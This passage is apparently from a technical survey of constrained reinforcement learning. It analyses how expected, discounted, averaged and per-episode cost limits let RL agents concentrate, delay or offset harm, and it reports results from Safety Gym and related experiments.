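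In Castellano's example the agent gains nothing from the spread in damage, but in other tasks it can earn more reward by concentrating harm in a few episodes. Suppose a cautious policy earns 10 per episode at no cost, and a reckless policy earns 50 at a cost of 100. With a limit of 25 on the expected cost, the agent can be reckless in a quarter of its episodes. It then earns 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 on average, at an average cost of 25.

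A moderate policy that costs 25 in every episode has to earn more than 20 to beat this mixture. If it earns 19, the constrained optimum is the mixture. The Lagrangian method gives the same result. With a multiplier of 0.4, the cautious and reckless policies both score 10 and the moderate one scores 9, and no other multiplier puts the moderate policy ahead of both. (In practice the multiplier may swing to either side of 0.4, so that training alternates between caution and recklessness; see the section on offsetting.) Whether a limit on expected cost favours rare disasters therefore depends on whether moderate behaviour in the given task earns more than the average of the extremes.

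Harm can also gather in particular starting states without any coin flip by the agent. Let p be the probability of one group of starting states and m the average cost in all other episodes. The constraint then allows an average cost in that group of up to:

(d − (1 − p) × m) / p

Suppose a delivery robot with a limit of 25 starts near a school in one episode out of 100. If its other episodes cost 20 on average, the episodes near the school may average (25 − 19.8)/0.01 = 520 each. The robot has a reason to use this allowance if hurrying past the school saves more time per unit of cost than hurrying elsewhere. For a given average cost in the other episodes, each episode in a rarer group can contain more harm. If the group makes up 1/40 of episodes and the others cost nothing, the allowance is 1,000 per episode, as in Rare.

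The same arithmetic can make an agent too careful. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example, reproduced by Chong and colleagues, in which the expected long-run share of time spent in bad states is limited to 12.5%. With probability 1/2, the process enters a branch where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent can choose between a reward of 10 per step and a reward of 20 per step that involves spending 10% of the time in bad states.

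Ten per cent is below the 12.5% limit, so an agent that started at the choice would take the larger reward. From the original start, taking it gives an average of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which exceeds the limit. To meet the limit, the branch with the choice can have at most (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%)/0.5 = 5%. The agent must therefore take the smaller reward because of the 20% on the other branch, even though it already knows it has avoided that branch. Haviv objected that this breaks Bellman's principle, which states that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point the plan reaches.

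Chong and colleagues add an example with the opposite result. A person wins a lottery with a small probability and then decides how to spend. The limit on the expected share of time spent broke is 30%. Losers are broke 20% of the time if they don't buy a yacht and 40% if they do, so they must not buy one. Winners can save their money or squander it. If the chance of winning is 1%, even a winner who is always broke afterwards brings the average only to 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.8%. Among policies that don't randomise, the optimal choice is to squander whenever the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, because winning is then so unlikely that the constraint no longer restricts what the winner does.

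Haviv proposed applying the limit to each run of the process instead of to the average over runs. This stops a run that enters the better branch from incurring needless cost, but no policy can comply in his own example, because half the runs enter the branch with 20%, which exceeds the limit. Chong and colleagues prefer a separate expected limit for each branch, and only for branches that the agent's decisions affect.

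For the delivery robot, this would mean a separate limit for episodes that start near the school. The fix is sensible when the designer knows in advance which groups matter and has enough data from each. Only about 100 of 10,000 training episodes would start near the school. The limit is still an average within each group, so the robot could be reckless near the school in one episode out of 40.

### Harm in one unbroken stretch

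An expected total also does not depend on how close together harmful steps are within an episode. That matters when the harm fades between steps, as heat does in a motor. Suppose each harmful step adds 1 unit of heat and the motor loses 5% of its heat at every step. Under Spread, the heat peaks at about 1.1 units. Under Early and Late it reaches about 14.5, and in Rare's bad episodes it levels off at 20. If the motor fails at 10, it survives Spread but fails under Early and Late and in Rare's bad episodes, although all four schedules have an expected total cost of 25.

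Eckel and colleagues measure the longest unbroken run of costly steps with a metric they call expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They illustrate it in Circle2D, a two-dimensional environment with a region the agent should avoid. Two paths through the environment have similar total costs, but one has eight harmful steps in a row and the other has at most three.

In Circle2D-1, an agent trained with a Lagrangian form of the standard algorithm SAC finished training with an average cost of 3.32, while one trained with TRPO-Lagrangian finished at 9.39. The SAC agent was clearly safer by this usual measure, but its EMCC was higher throughout training, so its violations came in longer stretches.

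The costs describe the end of training and the EMCC describes all of it, so the two measures do not directly contradict each other. The TRPO agent also cut straight through the forbidden region, so its low EMCC reflects a quick crossing more than caution. The experiment does show that a low final cost is weak evidence that an agent spent little time in danger while learning. For a motor that overheats during training, the longer stretches in danger would be the more serious problem.

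EMCC cannot replace the total cost, because one harmless step resets its count of consecutive harmful steps. An agent that causes harm on every other step of a 1,000-step episode has 500 harmful steps but an EMCC of 1. EMCC also ignores severity, so eight light touches in a row count as much as eight hard collisions in a row.

### Mean cost against violation rate

Researchers can also report the violation rate, the share of episodes that exceed the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports it, whereas earlier work in this area judged safety by mean cost alone. The paper compares two agents that adapt to new tasks without changing their networks. Safe AD imitates the recorded learning of a teacher that tracks its budget. A-Lag does the same and adds a Lagrange multiplier, which it adjusts after each episode during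 deployment.

Two of the five tasks involve simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit they cannot observe. Each trial had a cost budget, drawn between 0 and 15, that stayed fixed for ten episodes. The excess cost is the average amount by which episodes exceed their budget, counting episodes within budget as zero. It equals the violation rate times the average overrun among the episodes that exceed their budget.

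| Task | Agent | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overrun | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 3.70 | 0.123 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 3.59 | 0.158 | about 13 | 1.99 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 5.55 | 0.356 | about 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 4.08 | 0.184 | about 12 | 2.23 |

In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost than Safe AD but exceeded its budget more often. The difference in mean cost could be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval includes zero, so the result is more safely read as showing that two agents with practically the same mean cost can differ in how often they exceed the budget. In Ant, the excess costs were almost equal even though Safe AD exceeded the budget about twice as often, because A-Lag's overruns were about twice as large.

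Which agent is safer depends on how harm relates to the overrun. If any overrun means failure, as when a battery runs flat, Safe AD is safer in HalfCheetah and A-Lag is safer in Ant. If damage grows in proportion to the overrun, A-Lag is safer in HalfCheetah and the two are about equal in Ant.

These figures also average over trials with different budgets. The mean budget was 7.5, about twice the mean cost in HalfCheetah, but an episode that costs 3 is still over budget in a trial with a budget of 2, even if other trials leave some of their budgets unused.

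Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag with its multiplier held at zero. In Ant, switching the multiplier on lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08. The average overrun grew from about 7 to about 12. Most of the rise in mean cost came from one of three training seeds, so it may not be typical. In the other four tasks, the multiplier lowered the mean cost. A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, and Kwon and colleagues warn that lower predicted costs need not mean lower costs over an episode.

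### Where an expected total is the right measure

A limit on the expected total suits harms such as gear wear, because the owner of a fleet of robots pays for the total wear, regardless of which robot caused it or when. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* names fuel and total exposure as quantities that suit a summed budget. It contrasts them with signals such as joint torque and muscle use in walking, where a violation shows that the current gait is getting worse and savings elsewhere do not repair it.

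An average helps the fleet's owner plan a maintenance budget because random variation largely cancels out over many episodes. Even under Rare, where a single episode costs either 0 or 1,000, the total over 10,000 independent episodes has a mean of 250,000 and a standard deviation of about 15,600, or 6% of the mean. Over a million episodes, the standard deviation falls to 0.6% of the mean.

Pooling wear across episodes also allows more wear on the routes where it achieves the most. If one delivery route needs 40 units of wear to be worth driving and another needs only 10, an expected limit of 25 allows both when they are equally common. A limit of 25 on every episode would rule out the first route and leave 15 units unused on the second, preventing only wear that the owner was willing to accept.

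This defence depends on three conditions. First, the harm has to add up, so that 1,000 units in one episode are as bad as 25 units in each of 40. Second, one party has to bear the total, as the fleet's owner does. If each episode involves a different patient, the one who is harmed doesn't benefit from the other 39 being unharmed. Third, the bad episodes have to be largely independent. If the same storm makes every robot in the fleet operate unsafely on the same day, an average over many years is little help in judging whether the owner can cope with that day.

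## How discounting, averaging and episode ends reward delay

The usual CMDP constraint discounts costs, so it gives late harm less weight than early harm. Designers often discount costs because this keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, and because most algorithms already discount rewards. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes a limit on the cost of the whole trajectory as suitable for total energy consumption, but writes that cost as a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a unit of energy used at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the sum.

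The table gives the expected cost of the four schedules with and without discounting. It assumes that Spread's first harmful step is step 0.

| Schedule | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 25 | 16.1 | 3.0 |
| Early | 25 | 24.7 | 22.2 |
| Late | 25 | 9.3 | 0.001 |
| Rare | 25 | 15.8 | 2.5 |

For Early, the discounted cost is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁴ = (1 − 0.99²⁵)/(1 − 0.99), or about 22.2. Late's cost is that sum multiplied by 0.99⁹⁷⁵, so its 25 harmful steps count about 1/18,000 as much. A limit of 10 on the discounted cost would rule out Early and allow the other three.

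### Permanent harm after 138 clean steps

Suppose the limit on the discounted cost is 25 and an agent has caused no harm for t steps. A cost of 1 at step t adds only 0.99ᵗ to the sum. Measured from step t onwards, the agent can therefore still incur a discounted cost of:

25 / 0.99ᵗ

This remaining budget grows by about 1% with every clean step. If the agent causes harm at every step forever, the discounted total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The budget covers this once 25/0.99ᵗ reaches 100, when t is at least ln 4 / −ln 0.99, or about 137.9. Sauté RL, covered in the next section, gives the agent such a budget as an extra input.

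After 138 clean steps, the constraint no longer restricts the agent. In a 1,000-step episode, it can cause harm at each of the 862 remaining steps, whereas an agent that starts causing harm at step 0 can do so for only 28 steps in a row before it has to stop permanently. If the task never ends, the total harm is unbounded.

Lowering the limit is a poor remedy. To guarantee an expected total of at most 25, the discounted limit would have to be about 0.0012, which is Late's discounted cost. That would rule out even one harmful step per episode during the first two thirds. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 works better, but an agent that causes no harm until step 935 can still cause harm at each of the last 65 steps.

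A third option is to apply the limit again from every step, so that clean steps in the past earn nothing. Let Vₜ be the expected discounted cost from step t onwards. The expected cost of step t is then Vₜ − γVₜ₊₁, and adding this up over 1,000 steps gives:

expected total = V₀ + (1 − γ)(V₁ + V₂ + … + V₉₉₉)

If every Vₜ is at most 25, the expected total is at most 25 + 0.01 × 999 × 25, or about 275. This is still 11 times the intended total, but less than a third of 862.

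### When delay earns more reward

The constraint permits delay, but an agent has a reason to delay only if it earns more reward that way. Suppose one unit of harm buys the same reward, b, at any step. If reward has the discount factor γ_r and cost has the discount factor γ_c, harm at step t adds b × γ_rᵗ to the discounted reward and γ_cᵗ to the discounted cost. The payoff per unit of counted cost is:

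b × (γ_r / γ_c)ᵗ

If cost has a smaller discount factor than reward, the discounted reward per unit of discounted cost rises with time, so the agent gains by delaying costly actions. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.95, this ratio is about 62 times as high at step 100 as at step 0. Even a 10-step wait multiplies it by 1.5, so waiting is worthwhile unless the later opportunity offers at least a third less reward.

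If the discount factor is smaller for reward than for cost, the agent gains by doing harm early. This can happen when a designer closes the delay loophole by counting all costs in full but still discounts rewards at 0.99. A unit of harm then earns 2.7 times as much discounted reward at step 0 as at step 100, so Early scores higher than Late.

When reward and cost have equal discount factors, the agent is indifferent between early and late harm. For example, 28 harmful steps at the start and 862 at the end both use up nearly the whole discounted limit of 25 and earn nearly the same discounted reward, so nothing in training favours the schedule with 28. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines the problem with separate discount factors for reward and cost. Ma and colleagues do the same, but set both to 0.99 in their experiments.

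### Discounted training and undiscounted scores

Safety Gym's formal definition leaves open whether to discount costs. Ray and colleagues write that the objective is usually a discounted sum, an undiscounted sum over a finite episode or a long-run average, and that each cost function takes the same form as the objective. To score agents, though, they compare the limit with the average total cost per episode, which is undiscounted. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that most benchmarks, including Safety-Gymnasium, also limit an undiscounted sum, while the standard deep learning algorithms estimate a discounted sum over an infinite horizon.

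*SaFormer* (2023), on agents that learn from recorded data, reports that its comparison methods kept within a limit on discounted costs, but all of them broke one on undiscounted costs. The undiscounted tests used the same limit of 4,300 for almost every task, so some of the failures may reflect how strict that limit was.

Ma and colleagues convert one kind of limit into the other. If harm may occur in a share p of the N steps in an episode, their discounted limit is:

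d = p × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

Safety Gym's limit of 25 in 1,000 steps allows harm in 2.5% of steps, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted limit should be 2.5. A designer who uses 25 without converting it allows harm in about a quarter of all steps.

The formula assumes that costs fall evenly over time, which is false for an agent that learns to delay them. Late passes the converted limit easily. An agent that causes no harm for 368 steps can cause harm at all 632 remaining steps and still pass. The formula can also be too strict on honest behaviour. Spread fails with a discounted cost of 3.0, but would pass if all its harmful steps came 20 steps later.

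The conversion works much better when the limit applies from every step. By the sum above, a limit of 2.5 on every Vₜ keeps the expected total below 27.5. Ma and colleagues' method comes close to this because it gives each state its own multiplier and trains on states from all parts of past episodes. They tested it in two Safety Gym tasks, converting a 10% limit on the share of harmful steps to a discounted limit of 10.

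| Method | Button task: episodes over 10% | Button task: reward | Goal task: episodes over 10% | Goal task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3 of 100 | 17.1 | 8 of 100 | 7.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 66 of 100 | 20.5 | 47 of 100 | 11.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 52 of 100 | 18.8 | 69 of 100 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 73 of 100 | 25.7 | 77 of 100 | 18.6 |

The improvement is large, but it is little evidence about delay. The other three methods limit a mean over starting states, so many episodes can exceed the limit regardless of when the harm occurs, and the experiment did not measure timing.

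The loophole also depends on how algorithms discount in practice. In theory, training on a discounted sum should multiply the update for an action at step t by γᵗ, so that late actions hardly matter. Mestres and colleagues mention leaving out this factor as a standard practical shortcut. Without it, an algorithm discounts each cost only from the action that led to it, so a collision at step 900 counts in full against the action that caused it at that step. The agent then has less reason to follow Late. The shortcut does not help when harm comes long after its cause. If a robot loosens a bolt at step 100 and the joint fails at step 600, the failure counts against the loosening with a weight of only 0.007.

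### Estimating the undiscounted total

Many algorithms predict how a change to the policy will affect its cost, and use the prediction to choose a change that stays within the limit. The standard prediction requires a discount factor below one. Dai and colleagues tested it on an agent that moves along a line for 100 steps, with a cost that depends on its position and a limit of 8 on the undiscounted total. The prediction errors were larger than the actual changes in cost, so always predicting no change would have been more accurate.

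Their alternative, gradient-based estimation, works with the undiscounted total directly. Let J(θ) be the expected total cost of a policy whose neural network has the parameters θ, and let Δ be a small change to them. The estimate is:

J(θ + Δ) ≈ J(θ) + Δ · ∇J(θ)

The gradient ∇J(θ) measures how fast the total cost changes with each parameter. To calculate it, the algorithm needs a differentiable simulator, which traces each parameter's effect through every step of the episode. The gradient's estimate of how an update Δ changes the cost has an error of at most ½ε‖Δ‖², where ε measures how sharply the gradient can change nearby. Halving the size of an update therefore cuts the error bound to a quarter. The full algorithm, CGPO, keeps each update small enough for the estimate to be reliable, and makes updates smaller still when its predictions are wrong.

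Dai and colleagues compared CGPO with other methods on four simulated control tasks, using five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of violations during updates in what they call safety-critical areas. CPO has no figure for HalfCheetah because it did not find an optimal policy within the limit.

| Method | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPO | 4.0 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
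| APPO (improved Lagrangian method) | 6.6 | 46.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| CPO | 6.0 | 30.7 | n/a | 24.6 |
| SHAC-Lagrangian (uses simulator gradients) | 46.3 | 50.6 | 65.9 | 57.5 |

CGPO had the fewest violations in every task, but removing the discount is only part of the reason. In a separate test on 100-step episodes, an estimator that used the simulator's gradients had a relative error of 0.001, compared with about 36 for one that did not. Access to the gradients was not enough either, because SHAC-Lagrangian also had it and did badly, which Dai and colleagues attribute to its multiplier reacting slowly.

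The need for a differentiable simulator is a serious restriction. The estimates were less accurate for HalfCheetah, whose simulation is less smooth than that of the simple line task. An algorithm can instead learn a model of the environment and take gradients from that, but this requires more computation.

### Tasks that never end

A limit on an undiscounted total doesn't work in a task that never ends, because even a tiny constant rate of harm eventually pushes the total past any limit. A limit on a discounted total can still give a guarantee for a fixed period. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) limits the discounted time that an agent spends outside a safe set, and proves that with a suitable limit, the probability of leaving the set before a chosen step T is at most δ.

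The proof assumes that some policy can stay in the set forever with a failure probability of at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, this limit is about one in 5,500 when T is 100 and one in 46 million when T is 1,000. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) similarly concludes that its own discounted constraint is a safe substitute for a joint chance constraint only if the discount factor is high enough and the period is short enough.

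Another choice for endless tasks is to limit the long-run average cost per step:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁] / n ≤ d, in the limit as n grows without bound

A limit on the long-run average gives late harm as much weight as early harm, but gives any finite burst no weight at all. If an agent causes one unit of harm at each of its first million steps and none afterwards, its average after n steps is 1,000,000/n, which shrinks to zero, so the agent satisfies even a limit of zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that undiscounted formulations ignore transient behaviour, meaning what happens before the system settles into a steady pattern. However, an inspector who checked the running average against a limit of 0.025 would find the agent in violation until step 40 million.

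A discount factor close to one lies between the two extremes. Moving γ closer to one lengthens the clean period required before permanent harm, but it also allows a longer run of harm at the start. Suppose a designer wants at most 2.5% harmful steps and uses the conversion formula for an endless task. With γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is 2.5, which allows only two harmful steps in a row at the start, or permanent harm after 368 clean steps. With γ = 0.9999, the limit is 250, which allows 253 harmful steps in a row at the start, or permanent harm after about 36,900 clean steps.

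Engineers can avoid both problems by limiting the total in each window of, say, 1,000 steps. The windows should overlap, because if they follow one another like episodes, an agent can run Late in one and Early in the next, which puts 50 harmful steps in a row although each window contains only 25. A sliding window, which always covers the latest 1,000 steps, would count all 50 together. To comply, the agent has to know when its recent harmful steps occurred, because each one stops counting 1,000 steps later.

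### Harm after the last step

Ending an episode creates a similar gap, even without discounting. If a warehouse robot leaves a box on a walkway at step 990 and someone trips over it 100 steps later, a 1,000-step episode ends before the fall. A designer can close part of this gap by running the simulation for a while after the agent's last action, or by adding a final cost for damage that the last state makes likely.

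An agent that can end its own episode can also stop further costs from being recorded. Suppose 400 steps remain and the agent expects to cause harm, at one unit of cost each time, on one in ten of them. Ending the episode immediately avoids 40 units of cost, so with a Lagrange multiplier of λ, the agent does better by stopping whenever the remaining reward is less than 40λ. The designer wants this if the robot ends the episode by parking safely, but not if it does so by falling over.

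The time left also affects how an agent should estimate future cost. At step 990 of a 1,000-step episode, an agent can incur at most 10 more units of cost, while in the same physical state at step 10 it can incur up to 990. Dai and colleagues therefore give the step number to the network that makes this estimate. An estimate that assumes the episode never ends is the same at both steps, so near the end it includes costs that the benchmark will never record.

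### A cost checked only at the last step

Some constraints check for harm only when the episode ends. Such a check gives Late a cost of 1 and Early a cost of 0, whereas discounting gives Early the higher cost. Spread also passes, because its last harmful step, step 960, comes before the end.

For the cleaning robot that Osei studied, the cost of 1 for undelivered dirt applies only at the last of the 40 steps, so a robot that carries dirt for 30 steps before delivering it incurs no cost. That is acceptable in this grid, where only delivery matters, but it wouldn't be if the dirt were toxic and dangerous to carry past people.

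Discounting weakens the check further. The training reward subtracted 2 for each unit of cost, with γ = 0.95. Picking up dirt raises the sensor's count by 1 immediately, while a penalty k steps later counts as 2 × 0.95ᵏ, which is less than 1 when k is 14 or more. Leaving aside a small extra reward for moving towards the next target, picking up dirt at least 14 steps before the end increases the discounted return even if the robot never delivers it. Covering dirt always loses 1 overall. Delivery still scores higher than carrying dirt to the end, but after a pick-up at the first step the discounted final penalty is only 0.27. The robot also could not tell when the check was coming, because its inputs were only the grid, its position and whether it was carrying dirt.

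The constrained agent, which covered nothing, still incurred a cost of 1 in its final test, so it must have been carrying dirt when the episode ended. But Osei says the final policy shows no such abandonment, and attributes the unfinished cleaning to the robot moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. A single test run cannot show whether the discounted penalty or the missing clock contributed.

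One fix would be to add the cost at pick-up and subtract it on delivery. Abandoning dirt would then never be worthwhile, and the undiscounted total would stay the same. But with the same discount factor and penalty, a delivery that took 14 steps or more would no longer be worthwhile either. The subtraction would also introduce a negative cost, which allows cancellation (see the section on offsetting).

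## Budgets that must hold in every episode

A limit on the mean allows one disastrous episode among many clean ones. The almost-sure cumulative constraint prevents this by applying the limit to each episode separately:

P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1

With a limit of 25, Rare fails, while Spread, Early and Late all pass.

The stricter limit can reduce reward. In the earlier example of the cautious, moderate and reckless policies, the best mixture earned 20 when the limit of 25 applied only on average. If every episode must stay within 25, the agent can never use the reckless policy, so its best option is the moderate policy, which earns 19.

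### Why the agent has to remember what it has spent

Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state alone is not enough for this constraint. They use the earlier example, where each move left brings 1 unit of reward and 1 of damage, but now no episode may contain more than Δ units of damage.

If a stationary policy goes left with probability p, it does so Δ + 1 times in a row with probability p^(Δ+1). With Δ = 5 and p = 0.1, this happens in one episode out of a million, which is enough to violate the constraint. The only stationary policy that complies always goes right and earns nothing. An agent that counts its moves can go left five times, then right, and earn 5.

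The agent only needs to remember its remaining budget, which is Δ minus the damage so far. Castellano and colleagues add this number to the state and prove that a policy based on the enlarged state can earn as much reward as any policy that uses the full history.

In this example, the stricter limit requires memory but doesn't reduce the average reward, which is also 5 under a limit of 5 on expected damage. The two limits also give equal average rewards when going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The agent with a budget then goes left until the fifth unit of damage and earns 5/0.6, or about 8.3, on average.

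Remembering the remaining budget adds many more states when there are several kinds of harm, each with its own budget. Three budgets, each a whole number from 0 to 25, multiply the number of states by 26³, or 17,576. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* that the best action can also depend on tiny differences in the budget. Suppose an agent has b units left and can choose between actions that use slightly less than b, exactly b and slightly more than b, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A small error in measuring b changes which action appears best.

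### The smallest budget that keeps an action safe

An agent also has to know how much of its budget to hold back. Let k(s, a) be the smallest budget with which it can take action a in state s and still be certain of never overspending. Castellano and colleagues show that k satisfies the following equation:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

D is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The maximum corresponds to the worst luck, and the minimum to the agent then choosing its safest action.

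Suppose a warehouse robot can drive along a ramp or a ledge. The ramp never causes damage. Driving onto the ledge causes 1 unit of damage one time in 100, and getting off it always causes 1 unit. The robot therefore needs a budget of 2 units to take the ledge, although the ledge causes only 1.01 units on average. A robot with 1 unit of its budget left has to take the ramp.

The algorithm solves the equation by setting every k to 0 and recalculating all of them until none changes. It has to start from 0 because the equation has many solutions (adding the same number to every k gives another), and only the smallest is the true minimum budget. With Δ = 0, the calculation identifies states from which the agent can avoid all damage, much like the backward calculation of Xiong and colleagues in the section on single steps.

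The algorithm needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rarest outcome has probability μ, the number of samples needed for each state-action pair is proportional to 1/μ. With 100 states, 4 actions and μ = 0.01, about 1,430 samples of each pair are enough to find every possible outcome with 95% confidence. If μ is one in a million, each pair needs about 14 million samples.

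A budget that must hold in every episode can be impossible to meet, just as a strict limit on single steps can. If every step of a 1,000-step episode might cause one unit of damage whatever the agent does, the worst case is 1,000 units, and no smaller budget can be guaranteed.

### Sauté RL

Most robots have too many states for such a calculation. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, train a neural network on the enlarged state instead. Their method has five steps:

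1. Start each episode with a budget of z₀ = d.
2. After each step, subtract the cost and divide by the cost's discount factor: zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ_c.
3. Give the agent the current budget as an extra input.
4. Pay the normal reward while zₜ is at least 0, and a reward of −n at every step where zₜ is below 0.
5. Train the agent with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

If costs are discounted, the division in step 2 makes the budget grow on steps with no cost, which is the delay loophole from the previous section. Sootla and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by setting the cost discount factor γ_c to 1 for their own method.

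Because the budget is part of the state, the problem no longer has a separate constraint. The best achievable reward V from state s with budget z satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, where r̃ is the reward from step 4, and s′ and z′ are the next state and budget:

V(s, z) = max over a of { r̃(s, z, a) + γ_r E[V(s′, z′)] }

The best action therefore depends only on s and z, and existing algorithms work without changes. The solution is approximate for any finite n, but as n grows, its value approaches that of the exact problem, in which exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty.

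Sootla and colleagues compared the method with others in a version of Safety Gym where a simple robot had to reach a goal near a hazard, with a cost budget of 20. The table shows the spread of costs over training episodes. One in ten episodes had a cost at or above the 90th percentile, and one in 100 had a cost at or above the 99th.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
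|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no constraint) | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| PID-Lagrangian (steadier penalty updates) | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian (limits the worst 1%) | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian methods and CPO kept their mean costs below 20, but at least a tenth of their episodes had costs of 52 or more. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the unconstrained agent's average cost, so a limit on the mean gave the other agents almost no reason to change their behaviour. The high-cost episodes are therefore not a failure of the algorithms. The CVaR agent did miss its target, since the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 33.

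Sauté TRPO was much safer and earned slightly less reward, but it was not perfectly safe. Its mean cost was 0.19 although at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the remaining episodes must have averaged a cost of at least 19. In another task, pendulum swing-up, none of 500 test episodes exceeded the budget. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, so testing alone cannot show that a constraint holds almost surely.

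A further experiment confirmed that seeing the budget helps the agent. Without that input, an agent balancing a double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed far worse. In the swing-up task, performance fell only slightly, because every episode started from nearly the same position and the budget was similar at the same step of each episode.

### A total is a limit on every step

A limit on the total can be rewritten as a limit on each step. Let bₜ be the budget left before step t:

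bₜ = d − (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ₋₁)

If costs cannot be negative, the total is at most d exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step. If the limit is met at the last step, the total is at most d. Conversely, if the total is at most d, the running total after any step t is also at most d, because later costs can only add to it, so cₜ ≤ bₜ.

A limit that shrinks in this way is more flexible than the fixed limit of 0.025 per step discussed earlier. With a budget of 25, it allows 25 steps that each have a cost of 1, and then no more.

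Wachi and colleagues use the equivalence to classify a budget as a special case of a per-step limit that changes over time. The comparison is slightly loose. A road speed limit is set in advance, so an agent can obey it without remembering how fast it drove earlier, but the remaining budget depends on what the agent has already done.

The proof fails if costs can be negative, because a later step can then reduce the total. Suppose the budget is 25, the first step costs 30 and the second costs −10. The total is 20, which is within the budget, but the first step exceeds its limit of 25. If the designer checks only the final total, the agent can do harm and offset it later.

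Checking the budget at every step stops the agent from exceeding it and making up for it later, but the agent can still build up credit in advance. After 100 good steps at −1 each, the agent has a budget of 125 and can cause harm for 125 steps in a row. Signed costs also weaken Sauté RL's penalty, because an agent that has exceeded its budget can bring it back above 0 and receive normal rewards again.

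### Spending the whole allowance

Even when costs cannot be negative, a budget does not discourage harm below the limit. If a unit of harm earns any reward, and the agent has no better use for that part of the budget later, the best policy causes the harm. In the double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues set a budget of 40 and tried six penalty sizes, and the mean cost per episode was between 37.6 and 38.4 for all of them.

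The budget also doesn't restrict when the harm happens. In the example of Castellano and colleagues, the optimal agent does all Δ units of damage first and then stops. It has no alternative, because going right ends the episode. In longer tasks, the agent has other reasons to concentrate its harm. Sauté RL's experiments discount rewards at 0.99 but not costs, which favours early harm. Any unused budget expires when the episode ends, so an agent with 25 units and 25 steps left can cause harm at every step. Rationing the budget over time would prevent both the early and the late concentrations of harm (see the section on combining constraints).

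The budget refills at the start of each episode. A limit of 25 per episode therefore allows 250,000 units of harm over 10,000 episodes, and an agent that can end its own episode can get a new budget at any time. To defend refilling budgets, Chen and colleagues give the examples of a game character that restarts with full health and a robot whose episode ends when its energy runs out. Such a budget is appropriate in these cases because the resource is restored. It is poorly suited to wear on a gear, which carries over to the next episode.

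Chen and colleagues contrast a per-episode budget with a single budget shared across all episodes. Once the agent uses up the shared budget, it earns no reward in the remaining episodes. This closes the loophole of a budget that refills every episode, but the agent can still use the whole budget in the first few episodes.

### After the budget is gone

With a finite penalty, an agent can also exceed the budget deliberately if the gain is large enough, and it has no reason to stop once it is over.

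Suppose the normal reward is 1 per step and the reward after overspending is −10. Each step after overspending then reduces the agent's total reward by 11. With three steps left, the loss is 33, so a harmful action that earns an extra 50 is worthwhile. The problem is worse when an action only might cause overspending. If overspending would reduce the agent's total reward by 1,000, an action with a one in 1,000 chance of overspending has an expected penalty of only 1.

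In Sauté RL, once the agent exceeds its budget, its reward is −n whatever it does next, so one more harmful step is penalized the same as 1,000 more. Similarly, a joint chance constraint doesn't count violations after the first. A larger n discourages overspending but gives the agent no reason to stop once it has started, and it can disrupt training. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of double-pendulum episodes with unusually high costs, but there were more of them at 10,000 and 100,000, an increase Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

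### Ending the episode

One response is to end the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this and gives the agent a single termination reward. This removes the second gap completely, since the agent can do no more harm once the episode has ended.

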